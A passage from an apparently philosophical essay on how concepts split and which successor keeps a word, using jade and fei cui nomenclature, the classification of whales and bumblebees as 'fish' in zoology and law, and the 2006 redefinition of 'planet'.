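Longy's view fits what happened in 1863 better than the other readings do. Mineralogists no longer needed "jade" in their own work once they had two more precise names, whereas chemists in the 1920s could hardly have done without "element". But our hesitation about new materials has another possible explanation. People know that jade is expensive and that sellers cheat, so they may be slow to call an unfamiliar stone jade even if the word is descriptive. Longy's view also doesn't explain why the common kind includes jadeite but leaves out other stones that carvers have used for just as long.

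### Why glass is not jade

Testing the purpose rule requires knowing what purpose the concept served before the split. Europeans first wanted jade as a medicine for the kidneys. If that purpose had decided the matter, neither mineral would have kept the word, since neither has any effect on the kidneys. By Damour's time, European buyers wanted the stone for its looks and rarity, so the concept had stayed in use for a different purpose from the one that introduced it.

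The Chinese evidence is better because it is much older than the trade in Burmese stone. Barnes describes how people used jade to show rank and wealth, in ritual and in burials. The early scholar Xu Shen listed five virtues of the stone, matching its lustre to charity, its sound to wisdom, its hardness to courage, its smoothness to equity and its translucence to rectitude. Jadeite arguably has all of these qualities, and it is tough enough for the same fine carving. If two successors serve a purpose about equally well, the purpose gives no reason to prefer either, and we should expect the word to become an umbrella term for both. This is a natural extension of the rule, which as stated covers only cases with a best successor.

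The same reasoning seems to count too many materials as jade, however. In 2012 Hughes and colleagues described buying white pebbles at a market in Guangzhou, which seemed to be Hetian nephrite. The group included experienced gemmologists, and it was the low prices that made them suspicious. Of seven pieces they had tested, three were nephrite. The other four contained gas bubbles and were about 14 per cent less dense than nephrite. X-ray tests eventually identified these four as glass with the composition of canasite, a rare mineral. The glass pebbles were good enough to pass as ornaments, yet nobody proposed that glass was a third kind of jade.

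The glass doesn't count as jade partly because it is brittle, so a carver couldn't use it in the same way. The main reason is probably that buyers want more from jade than its appearance. According to Barnes, the best white nephrite was selling for 3,000 dollars an ounce in 2010, more than gold. People who pay that much want a scarce natural stone with a long history, and they rely on the word to exclude cheap substitutes. A wider concept that included the glass would have served them worse, so the purpose rule gives the right result here.

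But in the early eighteenth century this reasoning would have excluded fei cui as well. It was then a foreign stone with no history, and people thought little of it. Ji Yun's account suggests that they accepted it as jade only after the court took it up and its price rose. Sellers pass off an imitation as something more expensive, so once fei cui cost more than nephrite, nobody had a reason to pass it off as nephrite. It also had its own name, so buyers knew what they were getting. The properties that the two stones share made it possible for fei cui to count as jade, but it seems to have been accepted because of fashion and price. Treating prestige as the purpose of the concept would not rescue the rule, because fei cui did not yet have prestige when people first had to decide whether it was jade.

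Serpentine is a harder case than glass, because it is a natural stone that the Chinese have carved since ancient times. At Xiuyan, near the border with North Korea, it occurs in contact with nephrite, and a single carving may contain both. Liu and colleagues object that gemmologists would then call only part of the carving jade. A Chinese carver would call all of it *yu*. Museums can also count serpentine as jade. Vassar College's entry for *jade (rock)*, in a thesaurus for describing collections, includes it. A cataloguer wants to find all the objects that belong to a tradition of carving, while a gem laboratory has to tell a buyer whether a ring is worth the money. People draw the boundary of the concept according to what they need it for, so it is difficult to speak of a single purpose that "jade" served.

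In Europe, habit alone would have been enough to keep "jade" in use for both minerals. Dealers were already calling the green carvings jade when Damour analysed them, and his new name let mineralogists distinguish the minerals while everyone else went on using the old word. Nobody had to make the choice that Aston and Paneth faced over "element". This outcome is compatible with the predictive reading of the purpose rule but is poor evidence for it.

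### Fei cui

The concept of jadeite has since begun to split too. Gemmologists found in 1984 that some fei cui contains kosmochlor, another pyroxene mineral, and in 1998 that some contains a third, omphacite. Some stones that jewellers had always sold as jadeite, including fine green ones, turned out to be mostly omphacite. Several laboratories responded by naming the main mineral on their reports, so a dealer might submit a bangle as "jadeite" and have it identified as "omphacite".

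Liu and colleagues propose that gemmologists use "fei cui" for all the pyroxene stones and keep "jadeite" for crystals they can prove are jadeite. One reason they give is that a rock should not share a mineral's name. Nobody calls marble "calcite", even when it contains nothing else, and nobody calls lapis lazuli "lazurite". They also argue that laboratories cannot reliably tell which mineral a stone mostly contains without cutting it. One vivid green gem gave the infrared spectrum of jadeite on its upper side and of omphacite on its lower side. Electron microscope images showed that its surface was mainly omphacite, with veins and patches of jadeite. Other researchers had suggested testing each stone in at least twenty places, but a necklace of a hundred beads would then need at least two thousand tests, all of them on the surface.

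Defenders of mineral names also argue that collectors want to know exactly what they have, and that a very expensive stone deserves closer testing. Liu and colleagues reply that collectors are a tiny part of the market and can pay for extra tests, and that the main mineral does not indicate quality. They regard gemmology as a service to trade, so they consider a name bad if it makes ordinary testing impractical, however precise it is. An older objection came from the gemmologist B. W. Anderson, who wrote in 1953 that a name needs above all to be clear, even if it is historically or logically wrong. By that standard, "jadeite" was a good name until laboratories began to report omphacite.

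The argument about testing is persuasive, but it supports any umbrella term for these stones, including "pyroxene jade", which Liu and colleagues themselves use to explain what fei cui is. Their case for the Chinese name rests on its age, on China's position as by far the largest market, and on its appeal to customers. To show that a mineral name would appeal less, they ask readers to imagine an advertisement for the timeless beauty of omphacite. Commercial interests are also fairly plain, since the sponsors of their book include a leading fei cui dealer. National Jeweler's *Mason-Kay Jade Adds Fei Cui to Jade Reports* reports that an American dealer adopted the term in 2025 to communicate accurately and to prevent the devaluation of omphacite jade. Some buyers, however, suspect that the term is meant to mislead them. In *As Jade Rides a Wave of Popularity, a Nomenclature Debate Nears Resolution*,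 Gomelsky quotes Hughes, who rejects a common Western belief that Chinese traders are using the term to trick people.

No single body can settle the matter. According to SSEF's *A Western look on Fei Cui and Jadeite nomenclature* (2013), a talk from a Swiss gem laboratory, one international association is responsible for the names of minerals, another for those of rocks, and the jewellery confederation CIBJO and various standards bodies for trade names. Hong Kong adopted "fei cui" for the rock in 2016. The Gemological Institute of America (GIA) compromised in 2023. Its reports still give the type of jade where appropriate, and their comments include "Fei Cui" with a note that the term covers all three minerals.

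CIBJO's *Jade Guide* (2026) takes no official position on how to name the stones. It accepts that practice may differ by region and that neither way of naming them is an unfair trade practice, though it warns that the cost of testing can be prohibitive for cheap stones. It also says that "yu" and "jade" have no exact equivalents in each other's languages, and does not ask anyone to make them match. In its own text, the guide calls the pyroxene stones fei cui.

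## Fish: different successors for zoology, trade and law

Disagreements about "fish" have been harder to ignore than those between jewellers and mineralogists about "jade", because the word appears in laws that set what officials may inspect or protect, and a court applying such a law has to settle on one meaning. Sixty years after Linnaeus classified whales as mammals, a New York jury decided that whale oil was fish oil. In 2022 a California court allowed the state to protect bumblebees as fish. If purpose decides which successor keeps a word, zoologists, merchants and lawmakers must have wanted "fish" for different purposes.

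### Animals of the water

The Roman encyclopaedist Pliny the Elder divided animals into land animals, water animals and insects. Lateral Magazine's *When whales were fish* recounts that he put whales and dolphins with the water animals although he knew that they had lungs. The Bible similarly has creatures of the sea, the air and the earth, and the historian Harriet Ritvo notes in *All the Fish of the Sea* that this division continued to influence naturalists into the nineteenth century. English keeps traces of the old category in "shellfish", "starfish" and "jellyfish". The category made sense for people who caught animals for a living, because they needed boats for both whales and cod.

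The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus, who published his classification of nature in 1735, at first left whales among the fish. He admitted that they resembled four-footed animals in having lungs and breasts and bearing live young, but he thought it mattered more that they lived in water and swam. In 1756 the French naturalist Mathurin-Jacques Brisson gave whales a class of their own. He agreed that their organs resembled those of quadrupeds, but kept the two groups separate because whales never left the water without risking their lives. In 1758 Linnaeus moved whales to the mammals, a class he defined by the suckling of young. Brisson complained that Linnaeus had followed his example in removing whales from the fish, but had then put them in the wrong class.

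The two men disagreed about which features should count, not about the anatomy of whales. The case for Linnaeus's choice is that suckling goes together with many other features. A naturalist who learned that an unfamiliar sea animal suckled its young could predict that it would also have warm blood, lungs and a four-chambered heart, whereas knowing only that it lived in water would let him predict little more than fins and a streamlined body. The London surgeon John Hunter, who published the results of a dozen dissections in 1787, found nothing fishlike in whales except where they lived and how they moved.

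### Fish and piscis

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used this episode in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) to illustrate what he called explication, the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one. He set four requirements for the new concept:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases in which they used the old one. Carnap did not require the two to be close, and he allowed considerable differences.
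- Exactness: there are explicit rules for its use, such as a definition, which connect it to other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it allows people to state many general truths. For a concept like "fish", these are empirical laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that simplicity only decides between candidates that already do well on the other criteria. Similarity is meant to ensure that the replacement still bears on whatever people wanted to clarify.

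Carnap took the old concept of a fish to be roughly that of an animal living in water. Zoologists replaced it with the concept of a cold-blooded vertebrate that has gills throughout its life. To keep the two apart he called the new one "piscis", the Latin for fish. Piscis does rather badly on similarity, since it leaves out whales and seals. Carnap thought zoologists were right to accept this. They could have defined some concept closer to the old one just as exactly, but its members would have had much less in common, so there would have been fewer general truths to state about them. (Even piscis has exceptions. The opah, a large ocean fish with gills, keeps its whole body warmer than the water around it.)

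This resembles the normative reading of the purpose rule, with the purpose specified. Carnap holds that scientific concepts are for stating general truths, so scientists should adopt the successor that does this best. But an official who inspects barrels of oil doesn't particularly need general truths about vertebrates. Carnap also uses a separate Latin name, which lets him compare the concepts without saying which one should be called "fish".

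Carnap denied that zoologists had refuted an earlier belief that whales are fish. He held that people who used "fish" for animals living in water had been correct to apply it to whales, and that zoologists later changed a rule of language because of newly discovered facts. On his view, the whaler of 1800 was right to call whales fish. Kripke thinks the whaler was mistaken about whales, and LaPorte thinks his sentence was too vague to be true or false. Linnaeus's hesitation is some evidence for LaPorte's view, at least about naturalists. If "fish" had simply meant "animal living in water", the whale's lungs would have been irrelevant, yet Linnaeus treated them as a reason against counting it as a fish. Carnap's account fits Pliny better, since Pliny knew about the lungs and seems not to have been troubled by them.

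### The lungfish and the cow

Piscis was more fruitful than the concept it replaced, but biologists have since found an even more fruitful way of grouping animals. After Charles Darwin, they explained most deep similarities between species by common descent. In the second half of the twentieth century, many came to insist that every formal group should be a complete branch of the tree of life, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. Mammals and birds each form a complete branch, but fish do not.

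The ancestors of lampreys and hagfish, which have no jaws, split from other vertebrates first, followed by the ancestors of sharks and rays. The remaining vertebrates then divided into the ray-finned fishes, which include salmon, cod and the great majority of living fish species, and the lobe-finned fishes, whose fins have a fleshy, bony base. The lobe-finned group includes coelacanths and lungfish, as well as the amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals that descend from lobe-finned fishes that moved onto land.

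A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, because the lungfish and the cow share a more recent common ancestor than either shares with the salmon. Any complete branch that contains both the salmon and the lungfish must also contain the cow, along with whales and people. The smallest complete branch that also includes lampreys contains all vertebrates.

| Candidate for "fish" | Salmon | Lungfish | Shark | Whale | Cow |
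|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals living in water | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Carnap's piscis | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Smallest complete branch with all fish | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ray-finned fishes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Neither of the complete branches in the table is a good successor. The larger one already has a clear name, "vertebrates", and calling it "fish" would count cows as fish without any benefit. The ray-finned fishes are a legitimate group, but restricting the word to them would exclude sharks, lampreys and coelacanths, which people also call fish.

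Zoologists still use "fish" in a sense very close to piscis, though they no longer treat it as a formal group. They define fish as all vertebrates except the branch that has limbs. The word is useful in practice because people who study animals with gills and fins need much the same nets, tanks and skills, whatever the animals' ancestry. But this reason is closer to a fisherman's than to Linnaeus's reasons for moving the whales. If the purpose of the concept in zoology was to group the animals that have most in common, the purpose rule doesn't support keeping the word for this meaning, and zoologists probably kept it largely out of habit.

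### Strawson's objection

In a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to explication. He argued that a scientific replacement does not help someone who wants to understand an everyday concept. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Even an excellent textbook would not explain what he wants to understand. Mamin (2025), in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, applies the objection to Carnap's own example. If one speaker uses "fish" for the old concept and another uses it for piscis, they are talking about different things, so an apparent disagreement between them about whales may not be a real one.

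Carnap answered in the same volume that explication is meant for people who need more precision than the old concept provides. They do not have to master the old concept before giving it up, just as a scientist does not have to get the best out of a pocketknife before using a finer instrument. He added that the new concept can become part of ordinary language. This has happened with "fish", since most English speakers now learn as children that whales are not fish. Conceptual engineers such as Nado still argue about the example.

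The reply works well where the old concept was a tool for some further task that the new one does better, but less well where the question is about the old concept itself. Mamin similarly holds that changing the subject is often harmless, and sometimes the whole point, but that in some cases people need to be able to say they are still talking about the same thing. Mamin's example is rape. People once used the word in a way that excluded rape within marriage, and reformers want to say that those people misunderstood what rape is, which they cannot do if the word has merely acquired a new subject.

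This kind of problem arises with statutes, though whales hardly raise it in zoology. Lawmakers pass a law using a word as they understand it. If a court applies that law using specialists' improved concept, it may be enforcing a rule that nobody passed. In New York, a merchant stood to lose 75 dollars over which concept applied.

### Whale oil in New York

In 1818 a new New York law required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in the state. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, the legislature wanted to protect the public from contaminated oil, and set a penalty of 25 dollars a barrel for anyone who did not comply. Samuel Judd, an oil merchant and candlemaker, bought three barrels of uninspected sperm whale oil. When the inspector, James Maurice, demanded the penalty, Judd replied that whales were not fish. Maurice sued him,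 and the case came before a jury in the Mayor's Court at the end of December. A newspaper report from the following month, reprinted in Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018), describes a very crowded courtroom.

Judd's chief witness was Samuel Latham Mitchill, a former senator and the best-known naturalist in the country. He testified that a whale was "no more a fish than a man", and that only lawyers and politicians still pretended otherwise. (Whales and humans still go together on either modern definition, since neither is a fish under Carnap's and both are if fish have to be a complete branch.) Maurice's lawyers admitted that science classed whales as mammals. But as Ritvo recounts, one of them, William Sampson, challenged Mitchill's expertise and stressed how much naturalists disagreed about the right method of classification. The lawyers also argued that a court should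 read a statute according to common usage, not the opinions of naturalists, so what mattered was what New Yorkers meant by "fish oil".

In his book about the trial, the historian D. Graham Burnett (2009) sorts the people with relevant knowledge into four groups: ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen, and merchants who dealt in oil. Each group had a plausible account of what a whale was, suited to its occupation. Whalemen knew a whale's skin and blubber better than any professor, and they generally spoke of whales as fish. In a reply to Burnett, the literary scholar Cyrus Patell quotes a nineteenth-century encyclopaedia on the custom of announcing that one ship had come home with three fish and another with four. Older law also called whales fish, and a statute of 1324 recognised the English Crown's right to them as "royal fish".

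The merchants' evidence was closest to the question, because the statute concerned a product and not an animal. "Fish oil" could have a meaning in trade that did not depend on what "fish" meant by itself. A leather dealer named Losee Van Ostrand testified that he understood the phrase to cover every kind of marine oil. When liver oil was unavailable, he and others in the trade used whale oil or a mixture. But Mitchill said businessmen distinguished fish oil from whale oil. The two sides also had money at stake. Ritvo points out that the buyers of whale oil, who were often owners of large tanneries, wanted the state to regulate it, while sellers such as Judd did not.

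The jury took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice, the inspector. Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot know exactly how much the law's purpose influenced the verdict. Maurice's lawyers relied mostly on the law's wording, but its purpose also supported their case. One witness said he had known of frauds in whale oil and thought inspection was needed to stop them. If the law was meant to keep bad oil off the market, it made little sense to exempt an oil that people adulterated. Burnett thinks the trial was also about whether men of science should have special authority in a democracy. Some jurors may have voted against Mitchill as much as for Maurice.

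Judd asked for a new trial. By then the legislature was considering another bill on fish oil, and the judge, Richard Riker, waited to see what it would do. The new law limited inspection to oil from fish livers. Riker reasoned that the legislature would not have needed to narrow the law unless the old one had covered whale oil, and he refused Judd's request. This inference is not very strong, because lawmakers also amend statutes to clarify what they originally meant or in response to complaints from merchants. The legislature had freed whale oil from inspection without having to decide whether a whale was a fish. Maurice, whose post was now worth little, resigned.

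Ordinary English speakers have since come to agree with Mitchill that whales are not fish, which is awkward for the predictive reading of the purpose rule. New Yorkers in 1818 did not need to exclude whales from "fish" to buy oil or read Genesis, yet their descendants replaced a concept that served them well enough with one that serves zoologists. One explanation is that they defer to experts about animals, as Putnam's division of linguistic labour would suggest. Another is that the older concept lost its main commercial use when kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps. Neither explanation alone accounts for the contrast with "jade", since buyers of jade also defer to experts, though jade still has a market and whale oil does not.

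### Bumblebees in California

The California Endangered Species Act of 1984 lets a state commission protect any native species of "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant". In 2018 conservation groups asked the commission to list four species of bumblebee. The commission accepted the bees as candidates, and associations of almond growers and other farmers sued. The Act's list does not include insects, but bees are invertebrates, and the commission relied on section 45 of the legal code that contains the Act. That section defines a fish as "a wild fish, mollusk, crustacean, invertebrate, amphibian", or a part, spawn or ovum of one of these.

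The trial court sided with the farmers, but the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022). The appeal raised two questions. The first was whether the definition in section 45 applied to the Endangered Species Act at all. The code's general definitions apply unless the context requires otherwise, and the farmers argued that the context did so here because the Act lists amphibians separately, which would be pointless if "fish" already included them. The judges agreed that this was a difficulty, but they treated the rule against redundant words as a guide to what lawmakers intended, not as binding.

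They gave more weight to the commission's 1980 listing of the Trinity bristle snail as a rare animal. The law then in force protected only birds, mammals, fish, amphibians and reptiles, so the snail could qualify only as a fish, as section 45 defines the word. When the legislature replaced that law in 1984, it kept the protection for animals already listed, and so accepted, knowingly or not, that a snail could legally be a fish.

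The other question was whether "invertebrate" in section 45 covered only aquatic animals. The legislature had added the word in 1969 with the support of state agencies that wanted to control the harvest of animals such as starfish, sea urchins, sponges and worms. The farmers argued that a word in a list takes its meaning from its neighbours, so "invertebrate", listed next to fish and crustaceans, should mean an aquatic one. The judges answered that some crustaceans, such as the common pill bug, and some molluscs, such as the Trinity bristle snail, live on land. They conceded that section 45 was ambiguous, and resolved the question by relying on the history of the 1984 Act and on a principle that courts should read conservation laws generously to achieve their purpose.

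Legal Planet's *When is a bee a fish?* (2022) calls the opinion long and thorough. Much of the opinion concerns the legislature's removal of the word "invertebrates" from the 1984 bill, which at first named them among the animals that the commission could protect. The Senate deleted the word in June and asked the wildlife department to report on whether to include invertebrates, then deleted that request in August. The farmers inferred that the legislature had decided against protecting invertebrates. The judges inferred that it had come to think the word unnecessary, because the department had explained that section 45 already covered them. Leaving the word out was also convenient for the department, because if the Act named invertebrates separately, someone would have to add them, for consistency, wherever else the code mentioned groups of animals.

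The judges' account of the deletion is possible but far from certain. A Senate committee had stated plainly that the amended bill would exclude all invertebrates. The judges dismissed this as a mistake because the commission had already listed three. The committee may well have been wrong about the law, but its statement is still evidence of what some lawmakers believed they were voting for. The state's Attorney General concluded in 1998 that the Act did not cover insects, and the department itself had sometimes taken that position after 1984. Most legislators probably never thought about bees, in which case they had no intention about them for a court to discover.

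The outcome of this case depended more on the law's wording than on its purpose. No judge could have protected a bee as a bird, however much the bee needed it, and the Act would not have helped bees if section 45 had said "shellfish" instead of "invertebrate". Purpose mattered where the wording left open whether the definition covered land invertebrates as well as aquatic ones. The 1969 definition was meant to manage what people took from the sea, which doesn't involve bees, but the 1984 Act was meant to save species from extinction, which applies to bees as much as to trout. By reading the definition in light of the later purpose, the court extended "fish" to animals that the people who wrote the definition had no reason to include.

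California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In an unusual statement, Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye explained that this did not mean the court agreed with it, and predicted that some people would still report that bumblebees were now fish under the law. She pointed out that courts had reached odder-sounding results. The United States Supreme Court had held in 1818 that the "seas" in one statute did not have to contain water, and in 2015 that a fish was not a "tangible object". The legislature could change the California statute if it disliked the outcome.

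### King Solomon's whales

The blogger Scott Alexander would see little wrong with a law that counts bees as fish. In *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), he imagines someone telling King Solomon that whales are not fish. The Hebrew word *dag*, translated as "fish", covers whatever swims in the sea. Solomon has one ministry for water animals, staffed by people who know about boats, and another for land animals. He refuses to move whales to the second ministry just because they have tiny hairs, as land mammals do. Alexander argues that Solomon has made no mistake, since he and the visitor agree on every fact about whales. In Alexander's view, a way of grouping things can be more or less useful for what people want to do, but it can't be true or false.

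Zack Davis, a programmer who has written a series of replies, thinks that this gives people too much freedom. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), Davis argues that categories are for making predictions. When somebody calls an animal a fish, listeners expect it to have the features that fish usually have, including many that nobody has mentioned. A category is good to the extent that these expectations come true. People can choose what they want to predict, but after that the facts determine which categories will do it well, and a new definition does not stop listeners from drawing the old conclusions. (Both writers were mainly concerned with how to classify transgender people, but the argument about whales does not depend on that question.)

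In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), Davis defends the zoologists' treatment of whales and dolphins by arguing that descent supports predictions about far more than habitat does. Animals that share a way of life resemble each other in the few respects that matter for that life, as dolphins and tuna do in shape. Animals that share ancestors also share genes, which affect almost everything about an animal, including features that no one has yet examined. The argument is essentially the one for preferring Linnaeus's later classification, with an explanation that Linnaeus did not have.

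Solomon's category passes Davis's test, though. Someone who hears that an animal is a *dag* can correctly predict where it lives and what equipment it takes to catch one, which is what the ministry needs to know. The two writers disagree only about categories drawn for some reason other than prediction, such as the one in section 45. Knowing that an animal is a fish under that section doesn't help anyone infer much about it, since it might be a trout, a frog or a bee. Alexander could reply that a lawyer can use the category to learn which animals the commission may regulate, and wants nothing else from it. This is true for readers who know that the definition exists. But a farmer who read only the list in the Endangered Species Act would never have guessed that it covered bees, and the Chief Justice expected the public to misunderstand the ruling for much the same reason. The legislature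 could have protected invertebrates without misleading anybody by leaving one more word in the list, as in the first version of the bill.

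## Planet: two sciences and one vote

The astronomers who met in Prague in August 2006 tried to settle what "planet" means in science, whereas California's legislature defined "fish" only for its own legal code. Publishers changed their textbooks, but many scientists who study Pluto still call it a planet. They agree with their opponents about its size, orbit and surface, and differ mainly in what they use the word for. This makes it hard to say which successor the purpose rule favours.

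### From wandering stars to Pluto

"Planet" comes from a Greek word for wanderer. *How do you define a planet?* (Howells, 2026) lists the seven planets of ancient Greek astronomy as Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, the Sun and the Moon, all of which move against the background of the stars. Astronomers did not count Earth as a planet because they took it to be the fixed centre of the universe. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in the sixteenth century, astronomers began using the word for bodies that go round the Sun, so Earth became a planet and the Sun stopped being one. According to Science News' *The definition of planet is still a sore point* (2021), scientists called moons "planets" or "secondary planets" until the 1920s.

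With telescopes, astronomers found Uranus in 1781, Ceres in 1801 and three more small bodies between Mars and Jupiter by 1807, which brought the number of planets to eleven. They found Neptune in 1846. In the usual story, which Lintott (2026) tells in the public lecture *Pluto Isn’t a Planet*, astronomers had found another fifteen small bodies in the same region by the end of 1851. They adopted William Herschel's word "asteroids" for the whole group, which left eight planets.

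Philip Metzger, a planetary scientist at the University of Central Florida, disputes this story. He and his colleagues examined hundreds of papers, textbooks and letters, and found that astronomers went on calling asteroids planets, sometimes "minor planets", well into the twentieth century. A 1951 magazine article still stated that thousands of planets circle the Sun. Metzger thinks this usage faded in the 1960s because better observations showed that most asteroids are irregular lumps, not because they have so many neighbours. He is a prominent advocate of Pluto's planethood, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since an astronomer could list eight major planets and still call Ceres a minor one. But the 1951 article is hard to reconcile with the idea that astronomers had simply stopped classing asteroids as planets a century earlier.

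In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto at the Lowell Observatory in Arizona while searching for a planet that the observatory's founder, Percival Lowell, had predicted from apparent irregularities in the orbits of the outer planets. Lowell expected it to have seven times the mass of Earth, and the New York Times reported that the new planet might be as big as Jupiter. In 1978 astronomers discovered Pluto's moon Charon, whose motion let them work out that Pluto's mass was about a sixth of our Moon's. The irregularities in Neptune's orbit later turned out to come from an error in the planet's assumed mass.

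Pluto was therefore an odd planet, but for a long time it was the only known object of its kind. In 1992 David Jewitt and Jane Luu found a second body beyond Neptune, and over the next decade or so astronomers found more than a thousand others in what they call the Kuiper Belt. Most were much smaller than Pluto, so it still seemed distinct. In 2005 Mike Brown of the California Institute of Technology and two colleagues announced Eris, which is slightly smaller across than Pluto but about a quarter more massive. Anyone who counted Pluto as a planet because of its size or shape now had to count Eris too, and any similar bodies astronomers found later.

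### Eight days in Prague

On 16 August 2006 a committee of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) proposed defining a planet as a body that orbits a star, is massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and is neither a star nor a satellite of a planet. This definition would have added Ceres, Eris and Charon to the existing nine planets, making twelve. Charon would have qualified as half of a double planet, because it and Pluto both revolve around a point in the space between them. The Space Review's *Inside the planet definition process* describes a huge poster of all twelve that the IAU's press office had already put up.

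Many members disliked the proposal. Some pointed out that our Moon, which is slowly moving away from Earth, would one day become a planet by the same reasoning that would make Charon one. Lintott thinks the main difficulty was that astronomers expected to find dozens or even hundreds more such bodies and felt that planets should be rare. He also recalls that astronomers who worked with telescopes wanted the definition to mention orbits, while planetary scientists, used to studying landscapes, cared most about what the bodies themselves were like.

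On 24 August the members adopted a different definition. A planet is a body that

- orbits the Sun,
- has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
- "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit".

Eight bodies qualify. A body that meets the first two conditions but not the third, and is not a satellite, is a "dwarf planet". Pluto, Eris and Ceres were the first three. The IAU (2006) reported that the majority for the definition was so large that nobody counted the votes. Another resolution would have called the eight "classical planets", leaving room for dwarf planets to be another kind of planet. It received 91 votes and lost heavily. Schilling, in *Planets and Dwarf Planets*, reported that the majority explicitly intended a dwarf planet not to be a planet. So the members rejected a chance to make "planet" an umbrella term like "jade".

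Many people have complained about the definition's wording. It mentions only the Sun, so none of the roughly 6,000 known worlds around other stars is a planet, and in 2018 the Union had to adopt a separate working definition for those. It also doesn't explain what clearing a neighbourhood involves. Hundreds of thousands of asteroids share Jupiter's orbit, and Metzger has remarked that on a literal reading there are no planets. Scientific American's *Pluto and the folly of planethood* adds two problems with Mercury. Mercury isn't quite the shape that the second condition requires, and according to a paper of April 2026, the Sun destroys small debris near its orbit in about four million years, whereas Mercury would need about seven million to clear it away. A footnote to the resolution avoids such doubts by naming the eight planets, but if a list decides the matter, the conditions are hardly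 needed.

These are mostly drafting faults, and supporters of the decision have suggested repairs. Wong (2026), in *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*, takes the third condition to mean that a planet's gravity dominates the space around its orbit. Jupiter passes because only its gravity keeps its companions where they are. Neptune passes too, even though Pluto crosses its orbit, because Neptune's gravity controls Pluto's motion. Smithsonian magazine's *Could Pluto Once Again Be Considered a Planet?* reports a 2024 proposal to replace the third condition with a range of masses. A planet would have to orbit a star, a stellar remnant or a brown dwarf (a body between a planet and a star in mass), and have a mass between 10²³ kilograms, enough to clear its orbit, and 2.5 × 10²⁸ kilograms, or 13 times the mass of Jupiter. Pluto's mass is about an eighth of the minimum.

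Rewording the definition would not answer a more basic objection. The farther a body is from the Sun, the more mass it needs to clear its orbit, because the orbit is larger. Alan Stern, who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, argues that even Earth would fail this test if it were far enough out. Interviewed for *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t* (Pearson, 2026), he complained that identical objects are sometimes planets and sometimes not, "just based upon their ZIP code".

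### The geologists' planet

Stern and his colleague Kirby Runyon defend another definition in Astronomy's *An organically grown planet definition* (2018). Under this geophysical definition, a planet is any body that is massive enough for its gravity to make it round but, unlike a star, has never undergone nuclear fusion. Its orbit doesn't matter. More than 100 known bodies in the solar system qualify, including our Moon. Runyon and Stern divide them into terrestrial, giant, dwarf and satellite planets.

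| Definition | Pluto | The Moon | A world orbiting another star | Total in the solar system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of 16 August 2006 | yes | no | yes | 12 |
| Adopted on 24 August 2006 | no | no | no | 8 |
| Geophysical | yes | yes | yes | over 100 |

The adopted definition is most useful for explaining how planetary systems form. Lintott describes a graph that plots the mass of each body orbiting the Sun against its distance. Eight bodies lie near the top, while the asteroids and the bodies beyond Neptune lie near the bottom. A theory of how the solar system formed has to explain this gap. According to Wong, part of the explanation is that Jupiter's gravity kept the material of the asteroid belt from gathering into a single planet, and Neptune's did the same in the Kuiper Belt. In this account, Pluto is material left over from the formation of the planets.

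The geophysical definition is more useful to people who study surfaces and interiors. Metzger gives the examples of comparing Mars with Pluto, Saturn's moon Titan and Neptune's moon Triton. Once a rocky or icy body is large enough to be round, it can also have mountains, an atmosphere or an ocean. When New Horizons flew past Pluto in 2015, it photographed mountains of water ice, dunes of methane and a plain of slowly churning nitrogen ice. A geologist studying how such ice flows may need to compare Pluto with Triton, and Triton's orbit around Neptune makes no difference to the ice.

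Neither definition fits its purpose exactly. In an interview for Science Friday's *Should Pluto be a planet again?* (2026), Stern said that Pluto and its neighbours have far more in common with Earth and Mars than any of them has with the gas giants. If so, the best concept for a geologist would be a round *solid* body, which excludes Jupiter. Stern's definition includes Jupiter, most likely because everybody has always called it a planet. The Union's roundness condition adds very little, since anything massive enough to dominate its orbit is presumably round already. The Union's definition also covers only our own solar system, whereas a concept for explaining how planetary systems form ought to apply to others too.

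### Two concepts or one loose one?

Brusse (2016), in *Planets, pluralism, and conceptual lineage*, regards the 2006 change as fairly mundane in itself. It interests him because "planet" looked like a single term for a single kind but covered two or more distinct concepts, each with its own scientific use. He uses the term's history to support the pluralist view that scientists in such disputes need not settle on one concept.

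The history of recent decades supports Brusse's view. From the 1960s, when spacecraft began to return data about moons, planetary scientists again described large round ones as planets. That usage makes sense only under something like the geophysical concept, yet children were still learning a list of nine planets with no moons on it. Runyon and Stern count at least 119 papers, from both before and after 2006, that treat round bodies as planets whatever they orbit. Brusse's view would also lead us to expect the disagreement in Prague between people who studied orbits and people who studied landscapes.

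The earlier record fits less well. An astronomer of 1880 who called both Jupiter's moons and lumpy asteroids planets was using neither concept. Metzger's group reviewed 200 years of scientific literature and found only one publication that used the clearing of an orbit to classify planets. The idea itself was older than the definition. Lintott mentions that the astronomer Gerard Kuiper argued in 1951 that Pluto, which he took to be at least as massive as Earth, would have scattered the comets from neighbouring orbits. But Kuiper was explaining where comets come from, not defining planets. Scientists in two fields seem to have inherited one loose word and gradually come to need it for different purposes. If so, the historical reading of the purpose rule cannot settle what the word referred to in 1880, because neither purpose was yet definite.

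### Pluto and the platypus

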